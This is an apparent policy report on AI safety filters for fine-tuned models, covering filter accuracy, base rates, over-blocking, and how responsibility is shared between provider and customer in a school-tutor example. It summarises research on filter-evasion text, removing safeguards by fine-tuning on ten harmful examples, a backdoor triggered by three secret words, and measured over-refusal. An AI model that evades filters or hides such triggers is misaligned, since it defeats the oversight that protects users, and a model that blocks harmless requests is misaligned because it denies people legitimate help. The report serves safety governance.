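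Larger filters are not reliably better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 open filters on 79,331 samples. The best, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, caught 84% of the unsafe content, while the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard missed up to 75%.

A filter that catches a harmful example can miss it once someone adds text designed to evade the filter. Kang and colleagues added such text to harmful examples that five leading filters had all caught. A 5-billion-parameter version of Granite Guardian then missed 93% of the examples, and WildGuard missed 20%. This weakness matters less for a tutor whose pupils ask plain questions than for a public chatbot that strangers try to break.

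### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are right is

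$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. With *p* at 50%, about 99% of the same filter's flags would be correct. A customer who saw that figure in a product comparison could be badly surprised by how many flags are wrong in live traffic. For half of the flags to be correct in the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

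Real false-alarm rates can be higher than 1%. In tests for *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%, though 1,000 of the prompts came from a collection designed to provoke such mistakes. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of the same name, reports that the model's versions stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text requests from real use. At PGuard's rates, only about 2% of the flags in the example would be right.

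Reviewing all 10,890 flags at one minute each would take a person about 180 hours. A slower, more accurate second filter could check the flagged requests first. If it kept 95% of the harmful ones and cleared 90% of the harmless ones, 1,854 flags would remain, and 46% of them would be correct. The system would also miss 45 more harmful requests. A school might therefore send only the most serious flags to staff and show a helpful message for the rest.

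### Thresholds for medicine and security

The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If *q* is the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of letting a harmful one through and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one, then blocking is worthwhile when

$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose an AI tutor that wrongly blocks a pupil's request costs $1 in lost time, and a harmful answer costs $99. The tutor should then block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. For a doctor who needs drug information urgently, each mistake might cost $50, and the threshold would be 50%. A hospital might need a strict filter for patients and a looser one for doctors, even if both groups use the same tuned model.

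Li and colleagues measured this trade-off with 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from an American medical licensing exam. They also put three of the filters in front of OpenBioLLM-8B, a version of Llama 3 adapted for medicine, to see how many unsafe answers remained.

| Filter | Dangerous requests blocked, of 1,100 | Exam questions wrongly blocked, of 1,000 | Unsafe answers from OpenBioLLM-8B |
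|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 | 74 | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 1,044 | 53 | 0.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 1,063 | 38 | Not tested |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 506 | 2 | 34.0% |

Suppose a hospital's staff ask 100,000 questions, 100 of them dangerous. At these rates, Llama Guard would stop about 99 of the dangerous questions but also 7,400 harmless ones. OpenAI's model would stop only 200 harmless questions, but it would stop only 46 of the dangerous ones. These figures are approximate because the paper gives lower false-alarm rates in its appendix (6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma), and some of its percentages don't match its counts.

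Security companies have a similar problem because their work involves the language of attacks. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill" a computer process, which a crude filter might block. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that cloud platforms' filters often misclassified requests to review code. Raising the threshold for blocking would let security analysts work but would also let more real attacks through. A written policy that lets users review malicious code but not improve it may work better, if the filter can follow it.

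### Other languages

Good results in English may not carry over to other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests filters on safety policies grounded in African cultures. The filters did worse in African languages than in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard scored 97.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that training can also cause false alarms, because a filter may learn to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger and rate a harmless question as more dangerous in Urdu than in English.

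Some filters transfer well between languages. IBM trained Granite Guardian only on English data, yet its top four versions scored 85% or 86% on GuardBench, a test from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that also includes French, German, Italian and Spanish. These are all widely spoken European languages, so the result is weak evidence about Urdu or Welsh. NVIDIA's multilingual guard model supports nine languages, but not Polish or Urdu. The tutor company would have to test the model in both before relying on it.

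### Delay and cost

Filters also make users wait. GuardionAI, which sells a competing filter, reported delays for cloud products in *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. The median check took 169 milliseconds for Microsoft's product, 381 for Google's and 445 for Amazon's. The slowest tenth of Google's checks took more than 1.5 seconds. Checking both the question and the answer could add nearly a second to a typical exchange on Amazon Bedrock, which is tolerable in a written tutoring session but awkward in a spoken one.

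Running a separate classifier can cost more than running the model it protects. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, more than many of the tuned models in the experiments above. A smaller filter may be enough. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter model scored 90.3 on its own tests, compared with 90.5 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, and the small Qwen filter also did well in the independent comparison. Azure customers may pay separately for filtering, and Microsoft charges for both the check and the model's work even when the filter blocks the result.

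### What survives fine-tuning

The main advantage of a separate input filter is that it doesn't depend on the model, so it blocks the same requests before and after fine-tuning. In tests, OpenBioLLM gave unsafe answers to 62% of dangerous medical requests on its own and almost none with Llama Guard in place.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) argues that general filters may miss failures specific to one tuned model, such as harmful answers in a format it has learned. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 12 ordinary datasets raised its average harmful-response rate from 4% to 22% on two sets of harmful requests. The filter Llama Guard 4 missed 6.7% of the requests in one set and 53.6% in the other. If the filter's misses were unrelated to the model's weaknesses, about 1.5% of requests in the first set and 12% in the second would still get harmful answers. A filter can therefore make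 up for most of the refusals lost through fine-tuning on one kind of request, but only about half on another.

Their alternative is a small network that reads the tuned model's internal states and decides whether to refuse. It cut harmful answers to below 1% on every tuned model they tested, and performance on the customer's task fell by less than one percentage point on average. The network was trained on examples from the collection where Llama Guard did worst, which gave it an advantage in that comparison. A provider could install something like this on a hosted service, but a customer without access to the weights could not.

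Output filters are harder to judge. Unit 42 found that they raised few false alarms on cloud platforms, largely because the underlying models already refused many harmful requests. A tuned model that refuses less would give the filter many more harmful answers to catch, so tests with the original model may overstate how reliable the filter will be after tuning.

A customer can also damage the filter itself by fine-tuning it. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (*When Safety Geometry Collapses*, 2026) trained three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, and its output became incoherent. The test used only 20 harmful prompts and looked for keywords, so the exact figures mean little. But if a filter's output became incoherent, a system that treated unreadable verdicts as "safe" would let everything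 through. Customers who adapt a filter to their field should test it again, and the system should block or escalate a request when the filter gives no clear verdict.

### Harm that a filter cannot see

Some bad answers contain nothing that looks dangerous. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a model that read a patient's laboratory report and gave one enzyme's value as another's. A filter would need to compare the answer with the report to catch this mistake. Other medical errors include a wrong dose or a missing warning to seek urgent care. A general filter that screens for violence or self-harm would probably miss all of these errors, as would a filter that checked only the patient's question.

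Fine-tuning can make this problem worse. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on obviously wrong advice. A nutrition company that fine-tunes a model on slightly outdated lessons might therefore get professional-sounding bad advice that only a specialist filter or a knowledgeable person is likely to catch.

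Harm can also build up over several actions. Suppose the tutor can open the class register, write a summary and send email. Each action is normal, but together they could send pupils' medical details to the wrong parent. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points to newer tests that assess whole sequences of actions for this reason. Assessing whole sequences remains difficult even for filters designed to do it. *StepGuard* (2026) attributes 17.5% of missed cases to risks that spread over several steps, and 43.6% of false alarms to harmless uses of sensitive tools. Limiting what the tutor can do, for example by letting it email only the pupil's own teacher, would protect pupils without relying on the filter.

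### Always on, adjustable or optional

A provider can run a filter that customers can't turn off, run one that they need permission to weaken, or leave them to set one up. Suppose a standard filter suits 950 of its 1,000 customers and blocks legitimate work for the other 50. If the filter is always on, those 50 can't use the service properly. If customers have to set it up and only half of the 950 do, 475 customers who need it don't have it. If customers need permission to weaken it, the provider reviews 50 applications, and the other 950 are protected without doing anything.

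The case for an always-on filter is strongest where almost no customer has a legitimate reason for an exception, as with sexual content involving children. It is much weaker for violence or drugs, which hospitals, historians and moderators need to discuss. An optional filter gives customers the most freedom and avoids charging them for checks they don't need. But customers often leave settings unchanged, as they did with cloud defaults.

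Requiring permission could delay a hospital's launch if the review is slow, and a provider might approve large customers more readily than small ones. The provider could reduce both problems by publishing its criteria and letting the customer test the looser filter privately during the review.

**Privacy.** A mandatory filter scans everything users write, including medical and legal secrets. But a hosted model has to process the same text to answer it, and an automatic check doesn't require the provider to keep a copy or show it to staff. The privacy objection is much stronger when flagged conversations are stored or reviewed by people, and a provider can set separate rules for those practices. Customers with very sensitive data could run an open classifier on their own machines. *HE-Guardrail* filters prompts while they remain encrypted, but doing this for long conversations is still an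 unsolved problem.

**Usability.** Filters block innocent questions and often replace a good refusal with a useless one. In tests by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 96.2 out of 100 for answering dangerous medical requests safely and helpfully, such as by directing the person to a doctor. Adding the Llama Guard filter cut the score to 1.3, because it blocked requests before the model could respond. A distressed pupil who gets only "I can't help with that" may be worse off than one who gets the unfiltered model's careful reply.

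This is a good argument against crude blocking, but not against filtering by default. A system can check the answer instead of the question, so that a safe reply to an alarming question gets through. In its developers' tests, PGuard stopped 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers and a larger share of harmless questions. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a medical system that revises an unsafe answer instead of discarding it. Revision takes longer and may introduce new mistakes, but when someone asks about an overdose or a week without food, an answer that tells them where to get help is worth a few extra seconds.

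## Proposals for default protections and customer obligations

Most published proposals make the developer responsible for securing the original model and the customer responsible for securing the product it builds. They are much vaguer about who is responsible for the fine-tuned model. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI, is the most specific, but the company it makes accountable for fine-tuning may be unable to see the tuned model. Researchers have given clearer advice, including testing safety again after every fine-tuning job. The underlying disagreement is whether the provider should be responsible for everything it hosts, the customer should be responsible for what it changes, or each party's duties should depend on the stakes and on what it controls.

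### Responsibility matrices

Microsoft's responsibility matrix is a table that shows which party performs each task. In the accompanying text, Microsoft discusses building custom models but doesn't mention fine-tuning. It calls for a filter on harmful inputs and outputs at the platform layer, and has built one into its Azure OpenAI service. It suggests that customers add their own safety system at the application layer. Microsoft therefore covers input and output filtering, but doesn't specify who should check the model after its weights change.

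*Generative AI* (Manral, 2023), a proposal published by the Cloud Security Alliance, divides duties by type of service. Customers who rent machines and run their own models must check the training data and do all the filtering. A provider that hosts a ready-made model secures the model and the data behind it, and supplies "some" of the controls on prompts. Hosted fine-tuning fits neither description, because the tutor company supplies training data, like a customer who rents machines, but Microsoft hosts the resulting model.

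The alliance has since published a much larger scheme, the AI Controls Matrix. Its current version has 247 control objectives (measures an organisation should have in place) and a questionnaire of 320 questions for assessing them (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). A company can publish its own assessment or get an outside audit, so a school could ask a supplier for either.

The matrix assigns controls to five roles, and the tutor company could have three of them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) apply to companies that develop, train and distribute models, including fine-tuned ones. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) cover companies that build products on models. The tutor company also uses Foundry, so it fits the description of a customer in the alliance's *AICMv1.1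 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

The company's role matters because only model providers have to harden a model against attack. The Cloud Security Alliance says this work requires access to the weights. The tutor company does not have that access on Foundry, so if it counts as the model provider, it can do only part of this work, such as writing a careful system message or adding adversarial examples to its training file.

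Several other controls are "shared responsibilities". Model providers and application providers share the analysis of possible attacks. They and a third role must check that a model's documentation still matches its behaviour after an update, taking changes to the training data into account. This nearly requires a new test after fine-tuning. But the guidelines don't specify which company should test first or how far the others may rely on its results, so Microsoft and the tutor company could each wait for the other to test.

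The control on monitoring lists fine-tuning among the remedies for a model whose performance has declined. A company that followed this advice could restore its tutor's algebra scores but also weaken the tutor's refusals.

### One accountable company

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) presents a framework meant to stop companies from blaming one another. It describes a typical argument after a failure, in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. To prevent this, the framework uses a matrix that assigns exactly one accountable party to each activity. In such matrices, the accountable party usually answers for the result, while the "responsible" party does the work.

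For fine-tuning, the Coalition for Secure AI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible for doing the work, with support from the platform and the organisation using the product. In the tutor's case, OpenAI would be accountable, the tutor company would do the work, and Microsoft and the schools would help. But OpenAI cannot see the training file on Foundry, and Microsoft controls the tuned weights and runs the release check. OpenAI would therefore be accountable for a model that it might be unable to test or withdraw.

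The framework also counts companies that significantly modify a model for distribution as model providers. On that reading, the tutor company would be both accountable and responsible, and Microsoft would only have to support it.

The framework is no clearer about who should handle filtering. One table makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the organisation using the product responsible for it, which could leave the work to a customer such as a school. Elsewhere, the framework assigns output filtering to the application developer and "basic guardrails" to the hosted platform. Another table labels the customer's part of the platform layer "shared", meaning that both parties have duties, but labels the provider's part "provider-managed", meaning that the provider runs the layer and the customer inherits its controls.

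The one-party rule works better when a failure has separable causes. In the coalition's example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is responsible for documenting the model's weaknesses, the platform for keeping customers' systems apart, the application developer for limiting what the chatbot can reach, and the organisation for classifying its data. The rule is harder to apply to fine-tuning because several companies have shaped a single component.

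Unlike most of the other proposals, the framework also lists the evidence each party should keep. It places fine-tuning in the platform layer, where the main records are security audits, filter settings and a register of models. None of these would show whether a tuned model still refuses harmful requests. The coalition leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts.

### Advice from the fine-tuning researchers

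*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a 2024 Stanford University policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, first proposes that providers warn customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. The warning would require almost nothing of a provider, and it would correct the impression that clean data are enough to preserve those safeguards.

They also want policymakers to encourage companies to share their safety tools, so that customers can restore safeguards after tuning. Most companies keep these tools private, and the researchers argue that no one should withhold them for competitive advantage. Sharing would help, but it might not fully restore a model's safeguards. In the team's 2023 experiments, adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data cut the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst harm score from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far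 above the original model's rate. With 1,000 examples, the share was 22.1%.

The research paper on those experiments proposes more duties for the provider. It suggests that closed services could add mandatory safety examples to customers' data, test each tuned model and refuse to release those that fail. OpenAI and Microsoft have since adopted mandatory release checks. For open models, a licence could require specified safety checks or a particular training method, although the developer would struggle to enforce it.

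The brief also argues that policymakers should not treat closed models as safe simply because nobody can download them. Before today's release checks existed, the team removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. A hosted service can now add protections that the developer of a downloaded model cannot, but they help only if the service uses them.

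### A safety card after every fine-tune

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a standard "safety card" for each open model. Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 498 had a model card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but no explanation of what the developer had tested.

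The proposed card records how the model responds to direct harmful requests, reworded requests, role-play and conversations that escalate over several turns, along with the number of test requests, who or what judged the answers, and the date. Separate sections cover self-harm and child safety. A school could learn much more from such a card than from a general warning.

Each card applies to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes the model must update or replace the card with new evaluations. Even if the change seems minor, they should check for lost safeguards, at minimum by spot-checking important scenarios. The template is less consistent about when to repeat the full evaluation. One passage recommends testing after any fine-tuning, but another requires it only after "significant modifications". A customer who trained the model on harmless algebra lessons could easily decide that the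 change was not significant.

The paper answers four objections. The first is that disclosure is a burden. The paper replies that developers who build on models are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers, which is optimistic about small companies, since many lack the knowledge to test a model properly. The second is that developers will describe their own models too favourably, and the paper suggests outside audits and checks by the websites that host the models. The third is that licences are hard to enforce in court. The paper accepts this but argues that hosting websites could ask users to acknowledge the risks before downloading and could remove models linked to repeated misuse. The fourth comes from researchers who fear legal uncertainty, and the paper replies that clearer rules would reduce it.

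The proposal excludes closed models whose provider controls how customers use them, so it would not cover a tutor based on GPT-4.1-mini. The card would still suit such a tutor, since Microsoft could fill in the results of its release check and the tutor company could add its own tests with pupils' questions.

### The proposals compared

The table shows who would be responsible for each duty under four sets of proposals. The Stanford column includes the team's earlier research paper. The Cloud Security Alliance column combines Manral's proposal with the newer controls on model testing, monitoring and incidents.

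| Duty | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Stanford: Henderson and colleagues | Safety card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Customer manages training data | Model provider tests for data poisoning | Provider | Whoever tunes the model discloses the data sources |
| Training settings | Customer makes fine-tuning decisions | Model provider logs changes | Provider could add safety examples | Whoever tunes the model discloses the method |
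| Release check | Model provider validates safety; customer evaluates the model | Model provider checks the security effects of updates | Provider tests and blocks failures | Whoever tunes the model tests it again |
| Live filtering | Model provider accountable; organisation using the product responsible | Provider and customer split it | Recommended, but no party named | No duty |
| Use-specific testing | Application developer | Model and application providers share attack analysis | Customer | Whoever tunes the model |
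| Access control | Organisation accountable; platform responsible | Customer secures the application | Provider can attach safety conditions to access | Developer states whether controls exist |
| Incident reporting | Platform sends notices; organisation plans its response | Every party needs a response plan | No duty for provider or customer | Developer gives a contact |
| Retesting when the base model changes | Model provider publishes version changes | Three provider roles recheck documentation | Not covered | Whoever tunes the new model completes a new card |

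Henderson and colleagues give the provider most of the technical work because a closed service controls training and access. The safety-card proposal gives this work to whoever tunes the model because the original developer cannot monitor copies on other people's machines. The two proposals are compatible, since the first mainly concerns hosted models and the second downloaded ones.

When a provider retires a base model, the customer has to tune a new one, often by a deadline it did not choose. The biggest gap is that no proposal in the table requires the provider to allow enough time for testing. The matrices also contain little about defaults. They show which party is responsible for a filter but not whether the filter should be on by default.

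### The provider answers for everything it hosts

The best argument for this position is that the provider can protect every customer at once, including those who don't know they need protection. It runs the training, holds the weights and processes every request. A school harmed by a fine-tuned model would also know whom to contact, even if it had never heard of the company that supplied the training data.

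The strongest objection to holding the provider responsible for every mistake is that it doesn't know how each customer will use its model. Microsoft can test whether an AI tutor gives instructions for self-harm, but it cannot easily tell whether a history lesson suits a ten-year-old. If it were responsible for both, it might insist on reviewing each product or accept only large customers. A $2,000 review would cost $0.20 per pupil for a tutor with 10,000 pupils and $10 for one with 200.

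Customers could also deceive the provider. In one of the Stanford team's experiments, a model learned to refuse harmful requests unless they ended with three secret words. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of test requests without the words and 63.3% of those with them. It would be hard to justify holding a provider that had tested the model carefully responsible for such deliberate sabotage.

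Confidentiality is another concern. Henderson and colleagues warn that protecting closed models may require providers to inspect all customer data automatically. A hospital or law firm might object even if none of the provider's employees read the files. The provider could run the scan inside the customer's private workspace and keep only the result, but the customer would still have to trust the provider to do so.

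Strict rules might also push customers towards downloadable models. Suppose a service hosts 1,000 tuned models, 80 of which would be unsafe without a release check. A strict check cuts the unsafe share to 1% among customers who stay, but 20% of the models of customers who leave are unsafe. At least 369 customers would have to leave before the total number of unsafe models exceeded 80. Migration weakens the case for strict checks but does not necessarily outweigh their benefits. The result would be worse if the customers who left had the most dangerous products.

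### The customer answers for what it changes

ISACA compares the model's developer to a carmaker, the platform to a dealership and the customer to a driver. In this analogy, the customer must make sure that its training data comply with the law and must check the AI's answers. The best argument for this view is that the customer chose the data and the purpose, and knows who will use the product. This division of duties also works for downloaded models, where nobody else may be able to test the result, and it lets customers keep their data private.

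A customer who fine-tunes a model on a hosted service asks the provider to alter the model but cannot inspect its internals. Holding the customer responsible for changes it could not foresee would punish it without giving it a practical way to prevent them.

The cost could also be more than a small company can afford. The Stanford team's paper argues that the maker of a school tutor must make "the same safety investment as the original model". Taken literally, that would require a company with a few employees to match OpenAI's spending on safety. A more realistic duty would be to test the tutor on questions its pupils are likely to ask, using the provider's tools and standard tests.

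### Duties scaled to stakes and control

The third position gives each party the tasks it can do well and adds more testing for riskier products. Its best argument is that a school tutoring tool and an invoice-sorting tool both justify a cheap standard check, but only the tutoring tool justifies expensive tests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* similarly raises the possibility of requirements that become stricter as models become more capable or more widely used.

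The strongest objection is that companies would argue about the boundaries. A customer could describe a tutor for twelve-year-olds as a general education product to avoid extra tests. A provider could give up a control and then claim the related duty belonged to someone else.

Under the coalition's rules for AI agents, accountability moves from the user to the application developer as the agent acts more independently. At the highest levels, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent software, which conflicts with the rule of one accountable party. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* acknowledges that agents raise questions of responsibility that its existing matrix does not cover. This would matter to the tutor company if its product could email parents as well as answer questions.

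Clear triggers for extra testing would reduce these disputes. The provider could ask whether a product serves children, gives health advice or acts without human approval, and require more tests if any answer is yes. If a customer did not answer, the provider could apply the stricter rules. The contract would also need to name who acts first on each shared duty.

### The three positions applied to the school tutor

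Suppose the tutor company fine-tunes GPT-4.1-mini on Foundry and plans to offer the result in English and Polish. The table shows how each position would divide the work.

| Position | Microsoft must | The tutor company must | Record that proves it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider answers for what it hosts | Screen data, test the model in both languages, filter answers and approve the product | Describe its pupils truthfully and report problems | Microsoft's full test results and approval | Microsoft blocks or withdraws the tutor and compensates anyone harmed |
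| Customer answers for what it changes | Warn about lost safeguards and offer testing tools | Check the data, test the model, set filters and decide whether to launch | The company's signed test report | The company takes the tutor offline and pays for the harm |
| Duties scaled to stakes and control | Run the standard checks and keep the filter on | Test with pupils' questions in both languages and control who uses the tutor | Linked reports for the same model version | The party that missed its task pays; either can stop the tutor in an emergency |

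Suppose a Polish pupil asks the tutor how to fast for a week and it gives instructions. Microsoft's release check covered fasting only in English, and the tutor company never tested it in Polish. Under the first position, Microsoft would be responsible for the harm because it hosted the model. Under the second, the tutor company would be responsible. Under the third, the company would also be responsible, because testing the tutor's languages was its task. If Microsoft had stated that its check covered Polish, some or all of the responsibility would move to Microsoft.

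Under the third position, Microsoft would be responsible if the same failure occurred in English, provided that the original model refused the request and the standard check should have caught the change. The company offering the tutor would still have to remove it promptly after a teacher reported the answer.

The scaled position needs the most detailed contract because both parties have work to do at nearly every stage. The allocation below is one possibility.

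| Duty | Who acts first | What the other party does | Record | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Microsoft scans the file | The company removes personal data and explains flagged lessons | Scan result linked to that file | The job waits for a correction or review |
| Training settings | Microsoft supplies tested defaults and safety examples | The company explains any changes it makes | Log of settings | Microsoft restores the defaults or runs a larger test |
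| Release check | Microsoft compares the original and tuned models | The company reviews results for each type of harm | Scores for the exact version | Microsoft blocks release and the company tunes again |
| Live filtering | Microsoft turns the filter on | The company writes helpful messages for pupils and requests any exceptions | History of filter settings | Microsoft restores the filter or pauses the tutor |
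| Use-specific testing | The company tests pupils' likely questions in each language | Microsoft provides a private test area and standard requests | Questions, answers and reviewers' decisions | The company delays launch for the affected age group or language |
| Access control | The company decides who can use and deploy the tutor | Microsoft supplies secure logins and expiring keys | Access log | The company cancels the exposed key; Microsoft does so if it gets no reply |
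| Incident reporting | The company reports serious answers to Microsoft and the schools within a day | Microsoft checks whether other tuned models have the same fault | The conversation, model version and action taken | The company returns to a safe version or takes the tutor offline |
| Change of base model | Microsoft gives notice and tests the newly tuned model | The company repeats its own tests | Both sets of results for the new version | Pupils keep the old version while it is available, or use a tested model without the tuning |

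Schools would have a smaller role. They would report bad answers to the company and decide when pupils may use the tutor. OpenAI would tell Microsoft about known weaknesses in the original model, since it knows the most about how that model was trained to refuse requests. OpenAI would not be responsible for test results it cannot see.

Most of the tutor company's extra cost would come from testing the model on pupils' questions in each language. If nobody at the company reads Polish, Microsoft could offer a shared pool of reviewers and charge for each answer reviewed, so the company would not have to hire someone for a single test.

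The contract should treat a failed test differently from a skipped one. If the company finds that its tutor gives dangerous dieting advice and reports it before launch, the company should have to train the tutor further and test it again. If the company invents a test report, Microsoft should suspend the tutor and tell the schools why. If Microsoft skips a check it promised to run, it should pay the company for the retest and for any time the tutor spends offline.
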